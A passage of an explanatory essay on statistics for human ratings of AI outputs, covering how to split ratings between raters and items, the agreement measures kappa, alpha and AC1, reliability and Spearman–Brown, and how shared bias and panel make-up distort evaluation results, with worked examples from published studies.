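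These correlations are uncertain. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers may have been moderately able to predict results. Each idea also had only a few reviews at each stage, and noise in the scores makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the gap. Many reviewers of the written ideas assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the experiments were run, nearly all reviewers considered the results, and many criticised weaknesses that reviewers of the written ideas had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods.

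Some AI ideas also included work that was hard to do. One required native speakers of several languages to judge its results, and a reviewer of the written idea called this a possible major contribution. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished project then complained about the lack of human evaluation. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving those six out didn't change the main results. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

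The invented team's average of 5.4 is a rating of this kind. It measures five people's impressions of the proposals. A thousand more ratings from those people would measure their impressions more precisely but wouldn't show whether the research would succeed. Such ratings are still useful for finding proposals that are unclear, unoriginal or impossible to carry out. It is unclear how well they predict results in other fields, since this study covered only ideas for prompting language models, generated by an AI model from mid-2024.

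### More outputs or more raters

A team that can afford a fixed number of ratings has to decide how to divide them. If the invented team can afford 100 differences and every rater reads every topic, the standard error depends on the split as follows:

| Raters | Topics | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.60 |

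The best split has about a/b × √100 raters, which is 7 or 8, although anything from 5 to 10 is nearly as good. If raters differed more and topics less, the team would need more raters. Judd and colleagues similarly recommend, as a rule of thumb, adding to whichever sample varies more or, if both vary about equally, to the smaller one.

Studies that test the trade-off on real ratings seem to contradict one another. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per output and as many outputs as possible. They studied machine translation, where professional translators mark the errors in each translation and a formula turns the errors into a score. Their data contain nearly 140,000 ratings of sentences or short passages, from 181 documents that 15 systems translated into German and 13 systems translated into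 Chinese. Three translators rated each document.

Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a second study agreed with the first on every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Studies with one rating per translation agreed more often than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

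How the researchers assigned the work mattered even more. Results were far more stable when the same translator rated all the systems' versions of a document than when translations were assigned without this rule. For German, stability roughly doubled. The invented team gets the same benefit by having each rater score both proposals on a topic.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked at tests in which AI models predict human ratings, such as how toxic people find a social media comment. Few datasets have enough ratings per comment, so they fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and simulated the rest. They then created an ideal model and a slightly worse one, and checked how many ratings a significance test needed to tell them apart.

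One measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's prediction and the average human rating. With this measure, even 1,000 comments needed at least 25 ratings each. For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer comments with up to 100 ratings each were often better. But with a measure that counts how many comments each model predicts better, adding comments helped more than adding ratings per comment.

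Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, although one person usually rates many comments. They list this as a limitation, and the same four researchers studied the problem in a later paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They used datasets that record who gave each rating, and built thousands of artificial datasets by sampling from the real ratings in two ways. In the first, they drew ratings separately for each item, ignoring who had given them. In the second, they drew whole raters, so that a strict rater stayed strict on every item.

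In one dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Researchers used 5,000 ratings to compare the accuracy of a good model and a worse one. The p-value for the difference was 0.019 when they ignored which rater gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. When the two models were closer in quality, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings if the researchers ignored the raters' identities, but if they accounted for them, it wasn't significant even with 50,000, the largest number they tried.

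In another dataset, groups of raters had each judged batches of 20 comments for toxicity. Accounting for which group gave each rating raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On other measures, the number only doubled. The p-values behind these figures come from whichever split between items and raters worked best for each total number of ratings, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the change, which was upward on every measure in the main comparison.

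Three differences between the studies explain most of the conflicting advice:

- **What the human ratings are for.** In the study by Homan and colleagues, the average rating of each comment is the correct answer that the models have to match. If that average comes from five people, it is too uncertain to reveal small differences between models. Riley and colleagues only needed an average over many documents, so errors in single ratings largely cancelled out.
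- **Whether the raters change.** Riley and colleagues drew every simulated study from the same six or seven translators. Their results show how stable a ranking is when the same small pool repeats the work, and a new pool might rank the systems differently.
- **How much raters differ.** Professional translators who follow detailed guidelines probably disagree less than members of the public who judge whether a comment is toxic. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit less experienced raters, and they never had more than three ratings per translation to test it with.

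The formula for the invented team is consistent with the advice from Riley and colleagues. If the number of raters and the total number of ratings stay the same, only the middle part, b²/I, can change, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a new topic. If the five raters each read their own 20 topics instead of the same 20, the standard error would fall from 0.36 to 0.33, but the team would need 100 human-written proposals instead of 20.

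Adding raters would help the team more and take less work. Ten raters could each read half of the 20 topics, with five raters per topic. The total reading would be the same as with five raters who read everything, and no one would have to write another proposal. The standard error would be 0.31.

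## What agreement between raters does and does not prove

Many small studies with only two or three raters report how well those raters agree as evidence that the panel was good enough. *DeepSurvey-Bench*, for example, reports agreement among its three human raters that averaged above 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. To judge such a figure, readers need to know how researchers calculate it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

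Suppose raters A and D from the invented panel also state, for each of the 20 AI proposals, whether they would fund it:

| | D would fund | D would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would fund | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A would not | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Percent agreement is the share of proposals on which A and D gave the same answer, (9 + 6) / 20 = 75%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. A would fund 60% of the proposals and D 55%. If they had answered at those rates without reading anything, both would have said yes to 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the proposals and no to 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would have agreed on 51%.

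Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. The two raters disagreed on 5 of 20 proposals, or 25%. They gave 23 yes and 17 no answers in total, and two answers drawn at random from those 40 would differ 50.1% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.501 = 0.50, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. On a numerical scale, it can count ratings of 5 and 6 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 7.

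Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.49 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The cut-offs are conventions and don't show whether the agreement is high enough to support a study's claim.

### When one answer dominates

Kappa behaves oddly when raters give the same answer most of the time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. The table shows how well the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct. The last three rows are estimates that follow from the published figures if both scientists accepted about the same share of criticisms:

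| | Criticisms by human reviewers | Criticisms by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms judged twice | 568 | 340 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Both scientists: correct | about 470 | about 273 |
| The scientists disagreed | about 87 | about 42 |
| Both scientists: not correct | about 11 | about 25 |

The scientists agreed on 84.7% of the human criticisms, but their kappa was only 0.12, which suggests they were close to guessing. Each scientist accepted about 90% of the criticisms, and two people who accept 90% at random will agree about 83% of the time. Kappa is based only on agreement above that level, here about 2 percentage points.

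Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. If *q* is the average share of "correct" answers, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks as one answer becomes dominant. Here chance agreement is about 17%, so AC1 is (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = 0.81. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure for this reason.

AC1 also misses a difference between the human and AI criticisms. It is nearly the same for both, but the scientists agreed much better about which AI criticisms were wrong, and only kappa reflects this. By the estimated counts, at least one scientist rejected about 98 of the human criticisms, and both rejected only about 11 of those. At least one rejected about 67 of the AI criticisms, and both rejected about 25 of those. The 85% agreement is reasonably good for estimating what share of all criticisms is correct, but one scientist's verdict on a human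 criticism is a poor guide to another's when the aim is to pick out the wrong ones. If a paper prints the table of counts, readers can work out both the overall agreement and the agreement about which criticisms are wrong.

### Agreement on fifteen comparisons

Agreement between raters is estimated from a sample, but papers often report it without a confidence interval. When Kargupta and colleagues checked their AI judges of research proposals, two experts had 15 comparisons in common. They agreed on 12 for impact (kappa 0.625) and 13 for originality (kappa 0.766), and the paper concludes that experts can reliably assess both.

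A rough standard error for kappa is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) / (1 − c)

where *p* is the observed agreement, *n* the number of shared items and *c* the chance agreement. For impact, these are 0.80, 15 and 0.47, which gives 0.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.0, or from "fair" to perfect. If the experts had disagreed on one more comparison, kappa would have been 0.5. The formula is crude with so few items, but the interval for the raw agreement, which doesn't depend on it, is also wide, at 52% to 96%.

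In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers, with a kappa of 0.31. The interval of 0.23 to 0.39 shows that their agreement was fairly low. The two experts in the proposal study would have needed about 216 shared comparisons to estimate their kappa to within 0.1, and the estimate would apply only to that pair.

### Reliability

Most studies average several ratings, so whether two raters match matters less than whether another panel would give the same outputs similar averages. Reliability measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the outputs rather than from differences between the raters. For a single rating, it is roughly the correlation between two raters' scores for the same outputs.

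Averaging more ratings leaves the differences between outputs alone and shrinks the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, then

reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.5, for example, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has one of 0.83. The formula assumes that the extra raters are like the ones already on the panel.

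Si and colleagues' first study of research ideas is a good test because it did most other things right. The researchers measured agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for reviews at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, both major AI conferences. Si and colleagues suggest that ideas are harder to judge than papers because there are no results to look at.

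Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, reanalysed 228 of the ratings, which cover 49 human and 49 AI ideas. Most of the ideas had two ratings, and the average was 2.3. They too split each idea's ratings in half, 2,000 times, and correlated the two halves. For novelty, the average correlation was 0.26. Each half contains only about half the ratings, so they applied the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2:

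2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) = 0.415

The 95% confidence interval is 0.11 to 0.61. For feasibility, the correlation was 0.12 and the adjusted value was 0.22, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.47. The reviewers may therefore not have agreed on feasibility at all. Yu and colleagues call the adjusted values approximate because the halves were often unequal and the formula was not designed for rank correlations.

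Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, analyzed the same data differently and calculated a Krippendorff's alpha for novelty of 0.24 or 0.26, depending on how the calculation treats the scale. Two reviewers gave an idea the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. These rates are only slightly above the roughly 15% and 45% expected if reviewers scored at random with the same spread on the ten-point scale.

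The two reanalyses fit together well. If an average of 2.3 ratings has a reliability of 0.415, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of one rating at 0.23, very close to the alpha. From there it is possible to work out what more reviews would have achieved. The last column is the typical error in one idea's average, based on a standard deviation of about 1.8 for individual novelty ratings:

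| Ratings per idea | Reliability | Typical error, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| 2.3 (the study) | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.3 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would have taken about 13 ratings per idea for novelty. That is 1,274 reviews of the 98 ideas instead of 228, or nearly $32,000 at the $25 reviewers received per review. The estimate is uncertain, and the two ends of the interval for novelty give about 6 and about 73 ratings per idea. For feasibility, the central estimate is 33.

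### Why groups can differ when single ideas can't be ranked

With an average of 2.3 ratings per idea, two ideas would have to differ by nearly 3 points out of 10 to show with the usual confidence which was more novel, and few pairs did. But low reliability doesn't disprove the AI ideas' average lead in novelty, which was 0.76 points when each idea is counted once.

Averaging over 49 ideas reduces an error of about 1 point in each idea's average to about 1 / √49, or 0.15 points per group. The ideas in each group also really differ from one another, which brings the standard error of the difference between the groups to about 0.27. The lead of 0.76 is almost three times that.

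The number of ratings a study needs depends on its purpose. A laboratory that wants to find the best of 98 ideas and spend a year on it needs about 13 ratings per idea. A laboratory that wants to know whether its AI system's ideas are better on average than its researchers' needs only two or three per idea, if it has enough ideas and raters.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows the same pattern. In it, 105 computer scientists compared pairs of AI-generated research ideas from 24 systems. Where at least two experts had judged the same pair, they gave the same verdict on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Alpha was 0.61, which suggests many disagreements were between a win and a tie rather than between opposite winners. But when the researchers re-ranked the systems 200 times, each time using a random half of the experts, the average correlation with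 the full ranking was 0.98.

That figure is somewhat inflated because each half was also part of the full ranking it was compared with. Two separate halves would probably have correlated at about 0.92, which is still high. So experts who often disagree about single ideas can collectively produce a stable ranking of systems.

Averaging does not always make up for disagreement between raters. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether extra instructions improve AI-written plans for a cancer study. The effect on the experts' ratings was smaller than the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same plan, and the paper warns against treating the ratings as a precise measure of quality. But a gap larger than the effect does not by itself make the effect undetectable. In the study by Si and colleagues, two reviewers of the same idea typically differed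 by about 1.8 points on novelty, more than twice the AI's lead, and the lead was still detectable.

The more serious problem in the medical study is that the intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, was negative. Two experts' scores for the same plan were no more alike than their scores for different plans, so there is no sign that the scores separated good plans from bad ones. The paper lists possible causes, including a poor rating form, too little rater training and plans all of similar quality.

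The last of these would not be the raters' fault. Reliability is

variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance of the noise)

Suppose the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of the outputs also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability of one rating is 0.5. If the outputs are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability drops to 0.08, even though the raters are just as careful. Studies that compare several good systems will often have low agreement for this reason.

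### Noise or taste

The calculations so far treat disagreement as noise around a true score that more ratings would reveal. Some researchers reject this assumption for creative work. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes disagreement as a structural property of such evaluations. It cites Amidei and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the data are unreliable, because people interpret language differently.

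How a team should report the results depends on whether differences between raters are noise or taste. Suppose the invented panel gives one proposal 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7. Both average 5. If the differences are noise, the proposals are about equally good and the team should collect more ratings. If they are taste, the second proposal has two enthusiasts and two opponents. Its average hides this split, which is the most useful fact about it, especially for a funder who needs only one enthusiast. More ratings would then give a better estimate of how opinion divides, and the average would depend on whom the team invited.

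A team can check whether raters disagree because they hold different opinions or because their scores are noisy by giving them some of the same proposals again a few weeks later. If one rater gives a proposal 7 both times and another gives it 3 both times, they hold different opinions, whereas a rater who goes from 7 to 4 is adding noise. The check takes a few hours of reading, but raters may remember their earlier scores and so look more consistent than they are.

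Some disagreement comes from differences in knowledge rather than noise or taste. Of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, 80 linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. If one reviewer knows that someone published the idea two years ago and another doesn't, averaging their novelty scores won't give the right one. The team should show both reviewers the paper. Averaging makes most sense when no such evidence could settle the question.

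### Low agreement as a limit, high agreement as weak evidence

Under any of these readings, scores with low agreement can't reliably rank single outputs, and they are a poor standard for testing other measures. Yu and colleagues' AI novelty judge had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' average ratings, nearly identical to the experts' own adjusted figure of 0.415. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.30 to 0.25, so the AI judge could be much worse than the experts or much better. With ratings this noisy, even a judge that exactly matched the general expert opinion of each idea could reach a correlation of only about √0.415, or 0.64.

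High agreement removes this limit but doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. If the invented team told its raters to give one point for every experiment in a proposal, up to seven, the raters would agree almost perfectly, but the scores would have little to do with how good the research was. Raters can also share an error that isn't in the instructions.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between raters to support an AI judge. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. The AI judge's scores (GPT-6 Astra) correlated with theirs at 0.59. If 0.57 is the typical correlation between two experts, the average of all three experts' scores has a reliability of 0.80, far higher than in the study by Si and colleagues.

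Part of the reason may be that the ideas in *InsightPro* kept their original form. Si and colleagues rewrote theirs in a single style, so differences in polish or layout couldn't have made their reviewers agree. If the *InsightPro* experts and the AI judge all preferred well-presented ideas, that would have raised the correlation between experts, and between the experts and the AI judge, without making any of them better at spotting good research.

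Another experiment in the same paper shows that this happens, at least with AI judges. The researchers had an AI system expand short idea descriptions into detailed plans while keeping the core idea fixed. For one set of ideas, the average soundness score from GPT-6 Astra rose from 3.93 to 4.28 out of 5, and the average from a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rose from 3.65 to 3.88. The researchers conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed a description is. Comparing the two judges with each other would not have exposed this problem, because both gave higher scores to the longer descriptions. The researchers found it by changing the text while keeping the idea the same.

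## What happens when all the raters are the same kind of expert

If two AI judges both give longer descriptions higher marks, adding a third judge with the same bias won't reveal the error. Panels of people have the same weakness. If the invented team's five colleagues all overrate proposals that use their own laboratory's methods, adding five more colleagues who share that preference will leave the average too high.

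A rater's error here is the difference between the score they give an output and the average score the whole target population would give it. Some of this error is random, such as when one rater is tired or another dislikes the topic, and it mostly cancels out in an average. The rest is shared bias, which averaging doesn't reduce because it pushes everyone on the panel in the same direction.

If *r* is the correlation between two raters' errors, a panel of *n* raters is only as accurate as a smaller panel whose errors are unrelated:

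effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The same correction applies to several reviews of one project. When the errors of *n* raters have correlation *r*, the variance of their average rises by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of raters with uncorrelated errors who would do equally well.

| Raters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
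| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If raters' errors correlate at 0.5, going from five raters to twenty raises the panel's effective size from 1.7 to 1.9 independent raters. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 have a larger effective size than any number of raters whose errors correlate at 0.5.

The team can't calculate *r* from its own ratings. Two colleagues' scores may correlate because both recognise good proposals or because both like the same kind of proposal. To tell which, the team needs ratings from people outside the group.

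The confidence interval doesn't help, because it reflects only how much the panel's members differ from one another. Suppose reviewers at funding agencies would give the team's 20 proposals an average of 4.6. The interval from the five colleagues, 4.5 to 6.3, just includes that figure. If 20 colleagues produced the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to about 5.1 to 5.7 and exclude 4.6, so the team would be more confident in an average that is too high.

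A human control condition removes the effect of any leniency the colleagues share, but if they also share a preference for the kind of proposal the AI system writes, that preference still affects the difference between the AI and human averages.

### Where shared bias comes from

Members of one laboratory read the same papers and learn their standards from the same people. If none of them knows that someone published an idea two years ago, they will all score it as new. Shared training can cause the same problem across a whole profession. Surgeons, for example, might all underrate an answer that recommends trying physiotherapy before an operation. Most of the medical evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed drew all their raters from one specialty, so they ran this risk.

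A panel from one country may mark down advice that follows another country's guidelines. Raters who are friends of the authors may know which result the authors hope for, and hiding which system wrote each output doesn't fully solve this if the raters recognise the system's style.

People who agree to rate outputs also differ from people who don't. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguish two ways this can distort a result. First, researchers may recruit from the wrong population. For example, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tend to be younger and better educated than the general public. Second, raters may drop out for reasons connected with the content. If the people most upset by abusive text refuse to rate it, the remaining ratings come from people who mind it less. In two large datasets that the paper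 uses, 15% and 7% of recruited raters gave no usable ratings.

### Expert and general readers of the same texts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), two kinds of reader judged the same pairs of texts. The texts imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight writers produced the human versions, and nearly all of them had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. They followed detailed instructions and had no time limit, writing excerpts of up to 450 words for $75 each.

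Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by the author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works.

Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The 28 writers acted as the expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Three experts and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair, which produced 10,920 verdicts.

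The paper reports odds ratios, which here are the odds that a reader picks the AI text divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one, so 1 means no preference. Since a reader who rejects one text has to pick the other, the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, a reader who picks the AI text 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.25. The table therefore also gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. The shares for the fine-tuned model come from the paper, and those for prompted text are calculated from the odds ratios. The last two columns show agreement within each group.

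| AI text and question | Experts choosing AI (odds ratio) | General readers choosing AI (odds ratio) | Experts' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

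On the quality of prompted text, a study with only the experts would have concluded that trained humans write better than AI, while a study with only the general readers would have concluded the opposite. Both studies would have had hidden labels, a human control and a highly significant result. Converted to shares preferring the AI text, the 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 35% for the experts and 55% to 59% for the general readers, so recruiting more people of either kind would not have made the two studies agree.

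After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though general readers did by a wider margin. Readers compared 30 AI excerpts, one per author, with three human excerpts each. The result doesn't seem to depend on a few lucky AI excerpts, since readers as a whole preferred the AI's writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

The experts seem to have been reacting to typical AI style. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it, and this effect was much weaker among general readers. The experts may have been better at spotting weak prose, or they may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

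The same group of experts also wrote the human excerpts and judged them. All of them lived in the United States, since the university couldn't easily pay anyone without an American tax number. If American writing programmes teach a particular taste, it would have shaped both the human excerpts and the verdicts on them. Its influence can't have been overwhelming, however, because the same experts preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing.

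*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, describes the same writing task with 131 lay judges added. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only been prompted, and the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The lay judges preferred the AI text in both conditions. The experts appear to be the same 28 people, so the paper adds no independent evidence about expert preferences.

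The reasons readers gave for their choices help to explain the split. Both groups answered the same question about quality, but lay judges mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in the *New York Times* in 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. With that many people, random error is tiny. But they had all come across the quiz and chosen to take it, so the result may still differ from the public's view by several points.

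### Differences by background

The evidence on raters' backgrounds comes mainly from studies of offensive or unsafe text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the datasets that Pandita and colleagues reanalysed, which was built to study how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After careless raters were removed, 104 Americans from three age groups and four ethnic groups had each judged every conversation.

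Safety specialists at the company had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the 104 raters on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations only the specialists chose the unsafe label, and in 4% only the majority did. The specialists also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the public doesn't know or share. A team should trust the specialists on whether a conversation breaks company policy, but their labels would be wrong about a third of the time on whether ordinary Americans would object.

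*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user tells the chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it shows a large difference.

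If those percentages hold more widely, a majority of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time, and a majority of five Black raters about 84% of the time. With panels of 25, the figures would be 7% and 98%. Adding raters from the same group would make each panel's verdict more consistent but widen the gap between the two panels.

Across all the conversations, average differences were much smaller. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters from the United States and India and 1,340 conversations, using a model that allows for differences between individual raters and conversations. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. The Asian category included only 24 raters, men and women together, so this estimate could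 reflect a few individuals.

Safety ratings changed by about 35% with each step up in age group, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were, with at least three raters from each of eight world regions per comment. On some comments, the regional majorities split evenly. For example, most raters in Latin America and Oceania found one joke about a "child predator" offensive, but most raters in North America and Western Europe did not.

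Agreement was low everywhere, even among raters from the same region. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was between 0.09 and 0.14 within a region, and between 0.09 and 0.11 when people from one region were compared with people from elsewhere. Region still mattered in some places. The ratio of the first measure to the second is above 1 when raters agree more with people from their own region than with outsiders. It was 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 in North America and 1.00 in the region around China, where raters agreed with outsiders as much as with one another.

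Regional majorities differed most on comments that mention religious, gender or sexual groups. These figures probably exaggerate disagreement over ordinary text, because the researchers chose half the comments for being borderline. But they may understate disagreement between regions, because every rater was fluent in English, and fluent English speakers in Egypt or Brazil may be closer to American opinion than other people in those countries are.

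The studies of offensive text don't show that ethnicity or region affects ratings of research proposals or medical advice. Differences in raters' training and employment are more likely to matter there, and these studies don't measure them.

### The case for a narrow panel

Some outputs require trained raters. A general reader can judge whether an answer about knee surgery is clear, but not whether the recommended dose is safe. Adding raters without the necessary training would add noise and perhaps a new shared bias, such as trust in confident writing. The psychology students who repeated the scientific definitions study may have lacked the training to judge definitions of terms from medicine and physics.

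Experts also agree with one another more than general readers do, so a team needs fewer of them. In the fiction study, general readers barely agreed about quality. If we treat kappa on prompted text as the reliability of one verdict, three experts were about as consistent as 19 general readers (0.68 versus 0.62 by the Spearman–Brown formula). This measures only consistency, and the experts' consistency may come partly from their shared training.

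Diverse panels can also need larger samples. When Pandita and colleagues tested how many ratings it takes to tell a good AI model from a worse one by accuracy, they needed 10,000 on the D3CODE data, compared with 500 on a set of comments that Americans had rated for toxicity. Neither calculation accounted for which rater gave which rating. The datasets differ in other ways, but a panel that disagrees more will generally need more ratings for a clear result.

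Another argument is that a ranking may hardly depend on who is on the panel. In *Ideation Arena*, 105 computer scientists compared AI-generated research ideas, and the ranking of systems barely changed when Chen and colleagues used a random half of the panel. When they left out one research area at a time, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.998 on average. They conclude that the ranking is robust to the make-up of the panel.

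Those checks show that the ranking doesn't depend on a few eccentric raters or on one research area. They can't detect a bias that all 105 raters share, because any half of the panel would share it too. The panel was also less varied than its eight research areas suggest, since raters could name several areas and 89 of the 105 named natural language processing. The researchers recruited all the raters through academic social media.

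One result in the paper hints at such a preference. Between systems of similar strength, raters chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time for overall quality. Adjusting for length produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.84, a much bigger change than dropping half the raters produced. Longer proposals may really be better, since they can include more specific plans, so this result doesn't prove bias. But a check that reuses the same raters would not have revealed the possibility.

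Evidence from outside computer science would be more convincing, and the paper has a little. Four biologists and four physicists each made about 50 comparisons between four of the systems, and both groups ranked them in the same order as the computer scientists had. Two random orderings of four systems would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging. However, the systems were mostly far apart in the original ranking, at 1st, 2nd, 7th and 21st out of 24, and the biologists' confidence intervals for the top two overlap.

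### When a mismatch changes the conclusion

How far a one-group panel misses depends on two things:

error = share of the target population outside the group × difference between the groups

Suppose a publisher wants to know how often book buyers would choose prompted AI text over human text, and 5% of buyers choose like the MFA readers while 95% choose like the general readers. The AI text would win 0.05 × 27% + 0.95 × 57%, or 55.5%, of choices. A panel of MFA readers would put the figure at 27%, which is 28.5 points too low and wrongly suggests that buyers choose the human text more often. A panel of general readers would put it at 57%, which is 1.5 points too high.

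For the fine-tuned text, the same calculation gives 69.4%, so the experts' 58% is about 11 points too low, though they would still pick the right winner. Whether a panel is too narrow therefore depends on the claim as well as the people. An 11-point error matters to a publisher forecasting sales, but much less to someone who wants to know which text is preferred.

Using only one kind of expert causes no error if the panel is the whole target population. For example, a laboratory that uses an AI system to suggest projects for its own members needs only their opinions. The error is also close to zero when outsiders would reach the same verdict, as they would about whether a cited paper exists. The invented team cannot rely on either condition, because it claims that the proposals are "expert-level", most experts work elsewhere, and nobody has measured how differently they would rate the proposals.

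### Naming the population and recruiting for it

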